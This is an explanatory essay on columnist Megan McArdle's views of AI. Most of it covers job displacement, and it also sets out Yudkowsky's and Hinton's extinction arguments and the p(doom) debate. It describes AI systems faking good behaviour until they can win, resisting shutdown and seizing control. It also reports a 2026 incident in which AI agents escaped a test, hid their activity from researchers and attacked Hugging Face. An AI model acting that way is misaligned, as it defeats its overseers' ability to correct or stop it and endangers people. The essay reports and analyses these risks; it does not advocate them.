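# Megan McArdle on AI catastrophe and extinction risk

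## Who is Megan McArdle, and what do the warnings of AI catastrophe say?

Megan McArdle (born 1973) is an American columnist who writes mostly about economics, finance and government policy. She has written for *The Washington Post* since March 2018. She studied English at the University of Pennsylvania, earned an MBA at the University of Chicago, and started a blog in November 2001 while working for a construction firm at the World Trade Center clean-up. *The Economist* hired her in 2003, and she later worked for *The Atlantic*, *Newsweek* and *The Daily Beast*, and Bloomberg View. Her book *The Up Side of Down* (2014) is about failing well.

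McArdle describes herself as a right-leaning libertarian. Besides her *Post* column, she writes for *The Dispatch* and has two podcasts, according to her former *Atlantic* colleague Andrew Sullivan in *Megan McArdle On DC Elites In A Failing Republic*. She shares one, Central Air, with Josh Barro and Ben Dreyfuss, and the hosts bill it as a weekly chat "from the political center". She hosts the other, The Washington Post's *Reasonably Optimistic*, alone. Its blurb opens with "Enough with the doom and gloom", which refers to America's prospects, not AI. When she discussed AI around the 2025 TED conference, her host Jonathan Kay summed up the theme as short-term pain and long-term gain in *Lessons from the Luddites on Adapting to AI* (2025).

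### Three claims that often travel together

People who warn about AI may mean any of three things. The mildest is that AI will take over tasks and the people who did them will lose their jobs, or the pay and status that went with them. Economists call this job displacement. The second is that people may lose control of AI and be unable to correct or stop systems that act against their wishes. The third is that AI may cause human extinction, which is the clearest example of an existential risk. That term also covers permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future.

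Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, believes all three, for different reasons. In 2023, after he had left Google to speak freely, his biggest immediate worry was the labour market (Fortune, 2023). He later said of companies replacing workers, "That's not AI's fault. That is the capitalist system" (Nick Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). AI doesn't have to disobey anyone to displace workers. If anything, an AI that does exactly as it is told will displace more people, because employers can trust it with more of the work.

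Losing control of AI does not entail extinction. AI systems could conceivably run the economy and the armies, ignore every instruction to stop, and still leave people alive. Many researchers would still count that as an existential catastrophe. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), distinguishes loss of control from mass death. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reproduces a statement in which he expects that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks) would permanently escape human control if built without better alignment. He says only that "most people could die" in that case.

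The three claims also do not form a simple progression. A terrorist group might cause mass death with a pathogen designed by an AI that remained fully under human control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) sorts the experts' fears under two headings, people weaponising powerful AI and people losing control of it. A columnist can therefore predict turmoil in the job market without taking any position on extinction, or while dismissing it.

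### Why Yudkowsky expects everyone to die

The starkest warning comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and has written about the subject for more than twenty years. He and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The "it" in the title is a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques and understanding.

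Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument with how engineers make AI systems, which they say are grown rather than crafted. A training program adjusts billions of numbers, a little at a time, until the outputs score well, so nobody writes a modern AI's behaviour line by line. The resulting system works, but the engineers cannot tell from the numbers why it does.

The next claim is that training systems to succeed at hard problems produces systems that pursue goals. Solving a long problem means trying something, noticing that it has failed, and finding another way. A system that does this reliably behaves as though it wants the result, whether or not it has an inner life, and companies have strong commercial reasons to train systems to do this.

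The argument depends most on which goals an AI system ends up with. Training rewards behaviour in the situations that come up during training, and many different internal drives would produce the same good behaviour in those situations. Yudkowsky usually compares this to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, but it gave their descendants rough stand-ins for that goal, such as a taste for sugar and a liking for sex. Once people had the technology, they invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. In the same way, he argues, a system that behaved helpfully throughout training could have a goal only loosely related to helping people, and the difference would show once it had the power to rearrange its surroundings. Making the system more intelligent does not fix this, because it may understand what its makers meant and still have no motive to act on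 it.

In this argument, the system can threaten people without malice, because nearly any goal is easier to reach with more energy, matter and computers, and harder to reach once somebody has switched the system off. People use resources that the system could use, and they might build a rival to it. Unless its goals robustly include human survival, it has reasons to remove people and no reason to spare them. Since it is by assumption far better than they are at planning, persuasion and technology, it wins. Yudkowsky declines to say exactly how, arguing that a weak chess player can confidently predict losing to a strong one without being able to predict the moves.

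Yudkowsky does not expect engineers to fix the fault as they go along, because he thinks the first serious failure would kill the people who were supposed to learn from it. Bridge engineers, by contrast, can study a collapse and build the next bridge better. Testing weaker systems beforehand gives limited reassurance, because a system that cannot yet win has good reason to behave well until it can. The alignment method therefore has to work the first time engineers use it on a system strong enough to defeat it.

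Critics have attacked almost every step in this argument, most often the one about goals. The conclusion depends heavily on that step and on the last one. If training gives systems roughly the goals their makers intend, or if control fails gradually and visibly enough for people to recover, near-certain death no longer follows, though a considerable risk still might.

### Hinton's reasons, and Hinton's number

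Hinton has a similar worry but is much less certain. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Jason Ma, 2026) summarises a September 2026 interview with *The Atlantic* in which he imagined an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent AI might decide that the best way was to get rid of people. A really smart one, he said, would realise that the request was meant to give people a better world to live in. So his main concern is not an AI that takes instructions too literally.

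Hinton is concerned about subgoals, the intermediate aims that a system works out for itself on the way to the goal it was given. These include staying in operation, since a system that has been shut down can't finish anything, and gaining control. Hinton told *The Atlantic* that an AI much smarter than people will often take control away from them "because that's the way to get stuff done". He thinks this could happen even with a benevolent system. Present systems are not benevolent in the relevant sense: "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them."

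Hinton also doubts that the industry will produce kinder AI. According to Lichtenberg, he compares the race between AI companies with the competition between warring bands that shaped human nature, which rewarded loyalty to one's own group and nastiness to others. Companies compete to make the smartest AI, and hardly anyone, he says, puts much effort into making one that cares about people. He proposes giving AI something like maternal instincts, because a baby controlling its mother is about the only case he can find of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

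In a BBC interview on September 9, 2026, Hinton called 10% "a not unreasonable estimate" of the chance that AI wipes out humanity, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). The following month he gave *The Guardian* a range of 10 to 20% for the coming decades, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). His timeline has changed more than his probability estimate. He used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now says perhaps ten years or less, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026).

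In an April 2025 interview quoted in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, Hinton gave the same 10 to 20% as the chance that AIs "will take over", and called it a "wild guess". A takeover would mean that people lose control of AI, which is a step short of extinction. The same range has been used for both, which suggests that it reflects a level of alarm more than a calculation, and Hinton more or less agrees. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, complained that the number had no basis in science, Hinton replied in *The Guardian* that he was not making a forecast but wanted to convey that something very serious could really happen. He added that nobody would get into a car if told it had a 10% chance of rolling over. He also shares Yudkowsky's last premise, that people get no second chance if AI takes over.

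### The letter and the sentence of 2023

Two public documents brought these worries to a general audience in the spring of 2023, and writers still confuse them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the first, the pause letter, in March. Its signatories, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, asked all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop voluntarily. The labs were to spend the time developing shared safety rules that outside experts could audit.

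The letter's signatories described a race to build systems that nobody, including the builders, could understand, predict or reliably control. They asked whether machines should flood public debate with propaganda, whether society should automate away all jobs, including fulfilling ones, and whether anyone should risk losing control of civilisation. All three claims above appear in the letter in some form, and a person could sign because of any one of them. Yudkowsky did not sign it. He wrote in *Time* that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little, and he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs.

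The Center for AI Safety released the second document, a single 22-word sentence, at the end of May. The signatories declare that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton's name came first, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also signed. Fortune described the signatories as calling for urgent regulation, but the sentence doesn't mention regulation, a pause, or any other measure.

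The letter called for a six-month pause and gave a loose set of reasons, while the May statement warned only of extinction and made no demand. This helps explain how the head of a leading lab could sign the statement and keep building AI. A commentator's opinion of one is also poor evidence of their opinion of the other. Someone may think a six-month pause unworkable and still rank the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war, or may want a pause to protect workers and think the talk of extinction overblown.

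### The argument over p(doom) in autumn 2026

For three years, most of this debate stayed among specialists. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke out of a supposedly secure test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Ma, the agents had worked together and hidden what they were doing from researchers. Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among them. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, a more cautious request than the one in the pause letter.

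On September 8, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior people who sound measured in the press "express fear privately". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed. He put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. Hubinger was referring to future systems, and he called the risk from existing models "low", according to a report carried by Nairobi Law Monthly.

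Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views. In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I*, Matthew Yglesias (2026) says he thought little of the resignation at first because he was too familiar with the subject. Most readers had not known that AI researchers exchange estimates of p(doom), the probability a person assigns to AI causing an existential catastrophe.

The estimates are hard to compare because people use "doom" to mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Axios lists Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher, at 99.99% and Musk at about 20%. Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. In Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), Huang calls the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense".

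Even people who give the same p(doom) can hold different beliefs. Misuse aside, one person might think there is a 50% chance of losing control of AI and a 20% chance that everyone dies if that happens. Another might think loss of control has only a 10% chance but would certainly kill everyone. Both have a p(doom) of 10% if they mean extinction. If they mean loss of control, the first person's p(doom) is 50% and the second's is still 10%.

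Two days before Coxon resigned, the writer Robin Sloan (2026) noted in *Pacing consensus* that many people at the top of the industry now wanted to slow down. Sloan quoted Pachocki, who thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and who hoped voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace" until the labs shared safety standards. Amodei called for a slowdown that month, and his competitors Altman and Musk backed the call.

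Hinton thought this was better than nothing but still not good enough. He wanted the government to have independent evaluators test the models, and he compared good regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes. Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that in October he joined some 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence outright. The public mostly had other objections. Axios observed that Americans had been souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became part of the debate.

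## What has McArdle said about the dangers of AI?

McArdle's known writing about AI is mostly about work. She has no known statement on extinction, people losing control of AI, Yudkowsky or his book, Hinton, the pause letter or the alarms of autumn 2026. She may well have made one, because her *Post* columns are behind a paywall and much of her talk about AI is in long audio interviews. The Free Press' *The Queen of Unpopular Opinions* is an 81-minute conversation with her about "everything from AI to healthcare", most of which is available only to subscribers. Razib Khan's interview *Megan McArdle* ends with a discussion of AI, but non-subscribers can hear only a preview of about fifteen minutes. The lack of a known statement is therefore not evidence of whether she thinks AI could kill everyone.

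Her *Post* podcast comes closest to the subject. On October 30, 2026, she interviewed Kevin Roose, author of *The AGI Chronicles* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most mental work). The interview came seven weeks after Coxon's resignation and the extinction warning that the Pentagon rejected, both reported in Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026). According to The Washington Post's episode notes, McArdle and Roose discussed why the race for superintelligence, described there as "a global race that no one seems to know how to stop", is so hard to slow, and how much say governments could have in where it leads.

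Yudkowsky would agree with that sentence, but so would many people who worry only about jobs or China. It is also the *Post*'s publicity copy, so McArdle might not put it that way. A host can also ask a guest about a danger without saying how big she thinks it is.

Two earlier episodes also came close to the topic. In February, The Washington Post's *An economist explains why he’s still ‘bullish on America’* (2026) introduced her conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen with the words "Whether you’re an AI doomer or AI boomer". A doomer is someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. The notes then turn to talent, competition and how not to get left behind, which would matter little to someone who expected AI to kill them. On April 1 her guest was Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy. The topics listed by The Washington Post include scams, cloned voices, the limits that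 technology companies set on their own products, and who really controls the technology. That last question is about which people are in charge of AI, whereas Hinton and Yudkowsky ask whether anyone will be able to control it.

### The advice professionals gave to factory workers

Much more of McArdle's reasoning is available on jobs. In her April 29, 2024, column, *What happens when the professional class loses out to AI?*, she wonders whether professionals will accept the advice they have long given to factory workers.

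In the text printed by the Bend Bulletin (2024), an Oregon newspaper, McArdle writes that she was born just as the American manufacturing boom was ending, and that she later voted for Bill Clinton because she believed his answers. He argued that trade and automation made Americans better off overall, even though some factory workers lost their jobs, and that good policy could ease the adjustment. More young people would go to college and earn the wage premium, the extra pay that comes with a degree, while older workers could retrain for service jobs. She puts the premium at 40% in the year of her birth, 60% when she graduated and close to 80% in 2024. McArdle still thinks this advice was broadly correct.

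McArdle draws on history to explain why she expects AI to hit a different class of worker. She quotes the economist Daron Acemoglu, who wrote in 2002 that the idea of technology favouring skilled workers is "a 20th-century phenomenon". In the 19th century, steam-driven machines took over the work of many skilled artisans, and McArdle thinks AI will probably repeat that pattern. She writes that AI can already do "a surprising amount" of what people who work with words and symbols do, and that it is improving "with terrifying speed". She is referring there to the threat to careers, not to superintelligence.

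McArdle then turns to economists' usual reassurance that automation creates good jobs as well as destroying them, and that even people who miss out on those jobs share in a richer society. She accepts this but points out that, "as people like me kept telling them", it was equally true of the workers who lost their jobs in the China shock, when a surge of Chinese imports closed American factories. She cites a Congressional Budget Office report which found that average household incomes rose in every fifth of the income distribution between 1979 and 2020, and most in the top fifth.

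The workers answered that people care about what they produce and their social status, as well as what they can buy, and McArdle now makes that argument herself. Many of the workers ended up in retail or lower-level health care jobs, which have less status than the old factory jobs even when they pay as well. She writes that such work often demands "a combination of servility and soft skills" that assembly-line work did not.

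This is a large concession from someone who still defends the old policy. If relative position matters as much as she suggests, AI could make everybody richer and still leave many people feeling robbed. The income figures are also less comforting than they look, because an average for a fifth of all households doesn't track individuals. A machinist may have fallen from the middle fifth to the bottom one while both averages went up.

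McArdle's forecast follows from the point about status. If AI takes the prestigious jobs and leaves people to chop vegetables or help the elderly use the bathroom, working-class people will move up relative to everyone else, and incomes will become more equal, as they did in the mid-20th century. Politicians have long claimed to want this, but she expects educated people to revolt against it, much as working-class voters turned to protectionism and Donald Trump. She finds it hard to imagine upper-middle-class parents telling their children to look for steady work "in food service or a warehouse".

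She also expects some readers to say that this would be fine, given decent health insurance and a safety net. She applauds them but doubts that they are a majority. She thinks most families of that class will demand that the government help them keep what they have and pass it on to their children. McArdle writes that knowledge workers are "a lot closer to the centers of power", so presumably they would get more of what they asked for than the factory workers did.

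The danger in this column is therefore political, because it comes from an angry, well-connected class trying to keep its place. The argument depends on AI being better at desk work than at kitchen work. McArdle wrote that AI "still struggles with" the lower-skill tasks. If machines soon learn those too, working-class people won't gain ground on anyone, and the comparison with the mid-century economy fails. The educated would then have even more reason to revolt, and many others would have reason to join them.

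The Glittering Eye's *Automating the Professions*, a blog post written in reply, agrees that professionals will take automation badly and predicts that they will go through the five stages of grief, perhaps starting with denial. The post is about jobs and doesn't discuss extinction. It argues that lawyers and doctors have enough political clout to keep machines out of work that algorithms could do better, and that occupational licensing already protects them from foreign competition in a similar way. Professionals might therefore achieve the aims of the revolt McArdle forecasts without public protest.

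The blogger also expects generative AI to replace the cheapest entry-level professional jobs first, which he calls "almost entirely backwards" because junior engineers become senior engineers. A firm that stops hiring beginners saves money immediately but runs short of experts years later. One commenter, a former engineer, agreed that AI could do low-level design and asked who would then become the experienced engineers. Another thought AI was missing some critical pieces of how human intelligence works and that offshoring was the more pressing threat.

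The 2024 column treats the professional class more or less as a single group and does not discuss the loss of entry-level work. McArdle took up that subject on her podcast on November 6, 2026, with the legal journalist David Lat. According to The Washington Post's notes, they talked about AI taking over the simple work on which young lawyers used to learn their trade, and about what happens to any industry that loses "the first rung of the career ladder". They discussed the change as already under way.

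### The Luddites and the TED talk

McArdle gave her TED talk, *I’ll probably lose my job to AI. Here’s why that’s OK*, in Vancouver on April 9, 2025. The title refers to her own job, whereas in the column a year earlier she had mostly worried about her class. TED's summary of the talk is that many people could lose their careers to AI, "but that doesn’t mean we should stop its development".

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machinery in the 1810s because it threatened their livelihoods. According to Kay, McArdle argues that AI will do to millions of white-collar workers, who produce spreadsheets, memos and journalism, what mechanised production did to textile workers. The textile jobs are long gone in most countries, but industrialisation brought enormous benefits, and Kay says McArdle is confident that AI will do the same.

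According to Kay, McArdle also hopes for benefits beyond higher incomes. She expects AI to force the dismantling of many white-collar professional cultures, and she thinks this will bring benefits, some of which nobody can foresee yet. People could spend more time with their families and find jobs in things AI can't master, such as "providing real human connection".

That last idea is a change from McArdle's 2024 column, which gave helping an elderly person use the bathroom as an example of work that professionals would be furious to see their children doing. Such help is clearly a form of human connection, and in Kay's account of the talk, work of this general kind is part of the good news. Kay's account is only a host's introduction to a podcast, so we can't tell from it whether McArdle had come to think that people would get over the loss of status, whether she chose to stress a different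 side of the same change for a TED audience, or whether Kay chose the emphasis.

"Short-term" also understates how long the harm to textile workers lasted. The pay of English handloom weavers fell for decades, and a weaver who was middle-aged when the decline began had little hope of seeing the better wages that came later, though his grandchildren did. The comparison supports the claim that a society can end up much better off, but it is a poor guide to how displaced workers will fare, and McArdle at least admits in her title that she expects to be one of them.

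McArdle rejects the loss of careers as a reason to stop AI development, so TED's line about not stopping development does not answer Yudkowsky's argument about extinction. TED has also published the extinction argument, in a talk by Bengio on its technology podcast titled "Will AI make humans extinct?", and a listener could in principle agree with both McArdle and Bengio.

### Becoming an "AI prepper"

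On May 6, 2025, four weeks after the talk, McArdle published a column headed "If you haven’t been worrying about AI, it’s time to start preparing". Christopher Jones quoted parts of it the same day in the Falls Church Independent's *Column by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). McArdle writes that when she asks people what we are going to do about AI, most respond with "a blank stare or a shrug". She jokes that journalists are naturally wary of anything "that produces faster, cleaner copy than they can".

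McArdle predicts that AI will compete with people at writing articles, making videos and doing podcasts, which made up most of her work at the time. Anyone whose job involves "words, data or ideas", she writes, needs to become an AI prepper. Preppers usually stockpile supplies in case civilisation collapses, but McArdle means preparing for the ways AI will "disrupt society and especially work". Jones summarises her preparations as keeping an open mind, learning as much as possible about what AI can do, and working out how to use it to enrich one's life and help one's career.

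This advice is for individuals, and like prepping, it assumes that the disruption is coming and doesn't try to stop it. It is sensible for a single journalist, since learning the tools takes little effort and might save a job. It does less for journalists as a group. If everyone learns to produce twice as much copy and readers don't want twice as much, about half the writers will be surplus however well they have prepared. The 2024 column raised the question of what professionals would demand from the government in that situation, and the preparations Jones lists don't address it.

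Jones called the column "very sensible" but said it had also riled him up, especially the words "faster" and "cleaner". He pasted McArdle's text into ChatGPT and asked for a newspaper column in response, which took about five seconds. He thought the result sounded close to what a thoughtful journalist might write, and signed off as ChatGPT, "soon to replace" himself. Although it was meant as a rebuttal, the exercise largely supported her argument. The chatbot's column attributes several other opinions to McArdle, but its paraphrase is weak evidence of what she wrote. Jones's own complaint, like most of the responses she has had on AI, was about journalism.

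### Using chatbots as a journalist

In the spring of 2026 McArdle explained how she had followed her own advice. According to The Argument's *Yeah, this is going to suck*, she uses AI to find things to read, explain parts of academic papers and transcribe interviews. She also uses it to suggest cuts, improve her podcast questions, check facts and find arguments against a column's thesis before she publishes it. She told other journalists to treat a chatbot as an intern, a fact-checker and "a first-pass editor", and to use it for grunt work, "not to ‘inspire’ you".

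The list was modest, but the reaction was fierce. A philosopher at Rutgers said that in a healthier media culture the admission would "at the very least" get her fired, and a journalist called it "deeply embarrassing". Several others objected, more practically, that chatbots invent things and are therefore useless for research or checking facts. That objection has some force against a writer who trusts the answers, but much less against one who treats a chatbot as an intern and checks what it says. A chatbot that flags ten doubtful sentences is useful even if seven of them turn out to be fine. How far the objection applies to McArdle depends on whether she always checks.

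The Argument, a liberal opinion magazine, attributed the anger partly to politics, since McArdle is a centre-right columnist at a newspaper that many journalists think has declined, and partly to fear of a future in which editors feed facts into a language model and tidy up the article it produces. It thought the anger had little to do with McArdle herself and pointed out that she hadn't argued for such a future. The magazine bars its own staff from writing articles with AI but lets them use it for research, data analysis and preliminary fact-checking, which is close to what she had admitted doing.

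The magazine also offers a less cheerful version of the Luddite comparison. In the 1940s the American Federation of Musicians fought commercial recording because it feared recordings would hurt live performance. The musicians were broadly wrong, since revenue from live music has grown enormously. But jukeboxes and radios did replace many working musicians in bars and hotels. The magazine argues that people can obstruct progress and still have a legitimate grievance, and it suspects that journalists are about to discover their work is worth less than they thought.

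This fits McArdle's 2024 prediction fairly well. She asked whether professionals would adapt gracefully or "fight like hell" to keep what they had, and when she described adapting, a number of them said she should be ashamed. But a few hostile posts fall far short of the revolt she forecast, and some critics may have been defending standards they would have defended in any year.

### How her tone has changed

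Between 2024 and 2026 McArdle became more certain that AI would disrupt professional work and, on the whole, more cheerful about it. In April 2024 she wrote, ruefully, that she "suspected" AI was coming for a lot of professional jobs. A year later she wrote that she would "probably" lose her own and that this was all right. By May 2025 she was saying it was time to prepare, and by the following spring she was recommending AI tools to colleagues. Khan's undated notes on their interview mention AI's promise to revolutionise work and transform society, but the wording is his.

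It is less clear whether she came to expect faster change. She already found the speed terrifying in 2024, and in the passages quoted here she never says by what year the jobs will be gone. The headline's "It's time to start preparing" is more urgent than "I suspect", but headlines are meant to sound urgent, and someone else at the *Post* may have written it.

McArdle's podcast broadened its coverage of AI during 2026. In February she talked to Cowen about careers and to Jake Auchincloss, a Democratic congressman, about whether the country has enough electricity for the data centres. In April she talked to Ball about governance, followed by an episode called "The temperature is rising on AI. What comes next?", according to The Washington Post. In October she talked to Roose about the race for superintelligence. Any weekly show about public affairs would probably have broadened its coverage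 in the same way that year. Still, by the autumn McArdle was asking about more than jobs, although she returned to the subject of junior lawyers a week after the Roose episode.

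## How does McArdle reason about disasters, and does that reasoning apply to AI?

McArdle wrote about how things go wrong long before she wrote about AI. In her 2014 book, *The Up Side of Down*, she recommends taking more risks and learning from the ones that fail. In a March 2020 column, she explains why a danger that keeps doubling looks harmless until very late. Any conclusion about AI and extinction drawn from these works here is an inference, not her opinion.

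### Failing without betting the farm

McArdle thinks people are too quick to treat failure as proof that somebody did something wrong. In a passage from her book quoted in MPR News' *Megan McArdle on why it's good to fail* (2014), she writes that failure often comes from doing something very right, such as trying what nobody has tried before. She wants schools and employers to let people "fail early and often", provided the failures are "learning opportunities, not catastrophes".

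A listener to The Diane Rehm Show (2014) objected that some people go too far and believe failure is always okay. McArdle agreed, saying "you don't want to bet the farm". She described a chief executive who has his staff write their failures on an office wall and marks them down if they haven't taken enough risks. He lets them launch a product and withdraw it if it flops, but they mustn't lose a large part of the customer base.

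Coca-Cola broke this rule with New Coke. As McArdle tells it, the company ran the largest market research survey in history, got fantastic results, and then replaced the old drink when it could have sold the two side by side. It had asked shoppers whether they liked a free three-ounce sample without telling them that they would lose the old Coke, and they were livid when they did. The company survived because it listened to the complaints and reversed course within months.

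She was harsher about the Affordable Care Act, whose online insurance exchanges had recently launched disastrously. She said it was "structured to fail badly", because the whole law would fail if any one of several vital parts did. She borrowed an argument about probation from Mark Kleiman, a professor of public policy. The authorities let one violation after another pass and then send the offender to prison for ten years. People learn from small, prompt penalties, but this system gives them nothing to learn from until it is too late.

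McArdle also distrusts guarantees. She says in Reason's *Feel Like a Failure?* (2014) that "there's nothing as dangerous as perfect safety," and her main example is the American housing market before 2008. She told The Diane Rehm Show that decades of data showed house prices never fell nationwide. People in the business admitted to her that a sustained national fall would be a problem, but nobody prepared for one because it had happened only in the Great Depression. When she and her husband bought a house in 2010, they worked out what they could afford if they both lost their jobs and had to take work at half the pay.

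### The lily pads

*The Washington Post* published McArdle's column on the coronavirus on March 10, 2020, according to KFF Health News' *Different Takes*. She opens with an old puzzle, reproduced in HotAir's *When a danger is growing exponentially, everything looks fine until it doesn’t* (2020). A pond has one lily pad on it, and the number of pads doubles every day. If the pads take 48 days to cover the pond, they cover half of it on day 47. On day 40, McArdle adds, "you'll barely know the lily pads are there." They cover about 0.4% of the water that day.

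McArdle used the puzzle to explain why she and many others were worried about the virus while many people thought the worriers were panicking over nothing. By then the virus had killed about 4,000 people worldwide, far fewer than an ordinary flu season does.

NECSI's *Gradually then suddenly*, written the same month, used arithmetic similar to the puzzle's to argue for acting early and forcefully, though the puzzle alone doesn't recommend a policy. Known cases outside China were doubling about every four days, so a government that waited twelve days would face about eight times as many. Acting early could be orders of magnitude cheaper than acting later.

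Anyone who follows the lily-pad rule acts before the harm is visible, and so has to accept acting on a few false alarms in order to catch real disasters early. In 1976, for example, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread, and stopped when some of them developed a rare paralysing illness.

That month the economist Tyler Cowen, later a guest on McArdle's podcast, divided people into "base-raters" and "growthers", as the writer Jacob Grier reported. Base-raters judged the virus by how often past scares had turned out to be serious, and growthers by how fast this one was growing. McArdle was plainly a growther about the virus. But her book mostly encourages people to try things, see what happens and fix what goes wrong, which is poor advice if the damage is doubling in the meantime.

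Her condition about the farm makes the two positions compatible. Trial and error works when people can absorb the error, but early action is better when a delay could let the damage grow beyond repair. Applying her reasoning to AI therefore requires knowing what sort of failure AI is likely to cause.

### What carries over to AI

Her case for trial and error holds up well for job displacement. A law firm that finds mistakes in AI-drafted contracts can go back to using junior lawyers. A government that is slow to help displaced workers can help them later, though some will have suffered badly in the meantime. The history of the Luddites, which McArdle used in her TED talk, is relevant here because society survived that disruption.

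Extinction is different because nobody is left to learn from it. Yudkowsky argues that the alignment method must work the first time, and McArdle criticised almost exactly that kind of plan in the Affordable Care Act. His doubt about testing weaker systems resembles her complaint about the three-ounce samples, because how an AI behaves while people can still switch it off may not show how it would behave once they can't. If a system has reason to behave well until it can win, people face the pattern Kleiman described, with no penalty for a long time and then an enormous one.

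This doesn't commit McArdle to agreeing with Yudkowsky. Her rule is not to bet the farm, but he and his critics disagree about whether building AI is such a bet. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 can support either side. Everyone survived and could study it, which is how trial and error is supposed to work. But it might also be an early sign of a danger that is growing exponentially, like the few lily pads on the pond at day 40.

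The lily pads are an imperfect comparison. As they multiply, they necessarily cover more of the pond, but more capable AI is more dangerous only if something like Yudkowsky's claim about goals is true, which a growth curve can't establish. Epidemiologists in March 2020 also had case counts and a rough death rate, whereas nobody can count how many steps remain before people lose control of AI. Part of McArdle's point still applies, though, because the fact that AI has not yet killed large numbers of people is weak evidence that it won't.

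### Cowen's argument from uncertainty

Many people who like McArdle's case for risk-taking would also like Cowen's argument in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), written around the time of the pause letter. Cowen starts from the claim that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radical technology. Nobody knew at first that the printing press would bring both the scientific revolution and the writings of Lenin and Hitler, but he would still take it "in a heartbeat".

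Cowen concludes that the right attitude to AI is "radical agnosticism". He considers extinction a distant possibility, like every other specific future that anyone can describe. He suspects that people who argue about it at length talk themselves into pessimism, because it is easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how a complicated society will hold together.

He anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land. He answers that there is "no 'ongoing stasis' option on the table", because American dominance and the long period without radical technological change were ending anyway. He thinks AI at least offers large benefits, including help with other existential risks. He expects that if Americans waited, they would get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and he sees no prospect of an international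 agreement. He does support work on alignment and has funded some of it.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, called this reasoning the "safe uncertainty fallacy" in the Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Marginal Revolution, Cowen's blog). The fallacy is to say that a situation is completely uncertain and conclude that it will therefore be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, people would have no idea what was going to happen, and that would not reassure them.

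Alexander looks for a stronger version of Cowen's argument. Perhaps Cowen means that disasters on this scale are so rare that people should assume the risk is low until somebody proves otherwise. None of the roughly hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has wiped out humanity, which suggests a rate near zero. Alexander replies that one could just as well count the times a more intelligent human species succeeded a less intelligent one, and get a rate near 100%. The example is rather loose, since a species that evolves into another isn't really killed by it, but Alexander uses it only to show that the answer depends on what one counts.

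The hundred inventions are also less reassuring than they sound. If every major invention carried a 1% risk of killing everyone, humanity would still have a 37% chance of surviving a hundred of them (0.99^100). So the record is strong evidence against a 10% risk per invention but can't rule out 1%, even if AI is just another invention. McArdle's story about house prices similarly shows that a long run without a disaster is weak evidence of safety if the conditions that produced it have changed.

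If Cowen is giving extinction a 1% chance because it is one possibility among a hundred, Alexander also objects that anyone can shrink that number by inventing more harmless scenarios. Aliens who want to study humanity and aliens whose religion requires them to hand out gingerbread are not equally likely just because each is listed as one scenario. A lack of proof doesn't make the risk zero either. Alexander recalls that early in 2020 doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

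Alexander himself put the chance that AI would cause extinction at 33% at the time, so he thought humanity would probably survive. He is less convincing when he says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50%. That number also depends on how one divides up the possibilities, and he has just criticized Cowen for the same mistake.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, also replied to Cowen. He denied that his worry depended on any specific scenario. If people build something that is more intelligent than they are, runs faster and can copy itself, he expects it to end up in control of the future one way or another. He argues that most of what it might then do with the world would leave no room for people, so survival is the outcome that needs a special explanation. This reverses Cowen's argument, but it also relies on counting possible outcomes. Engineers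 train an AI to be helpful rather than picking its goals at random, and the dispute is about how well that training works.

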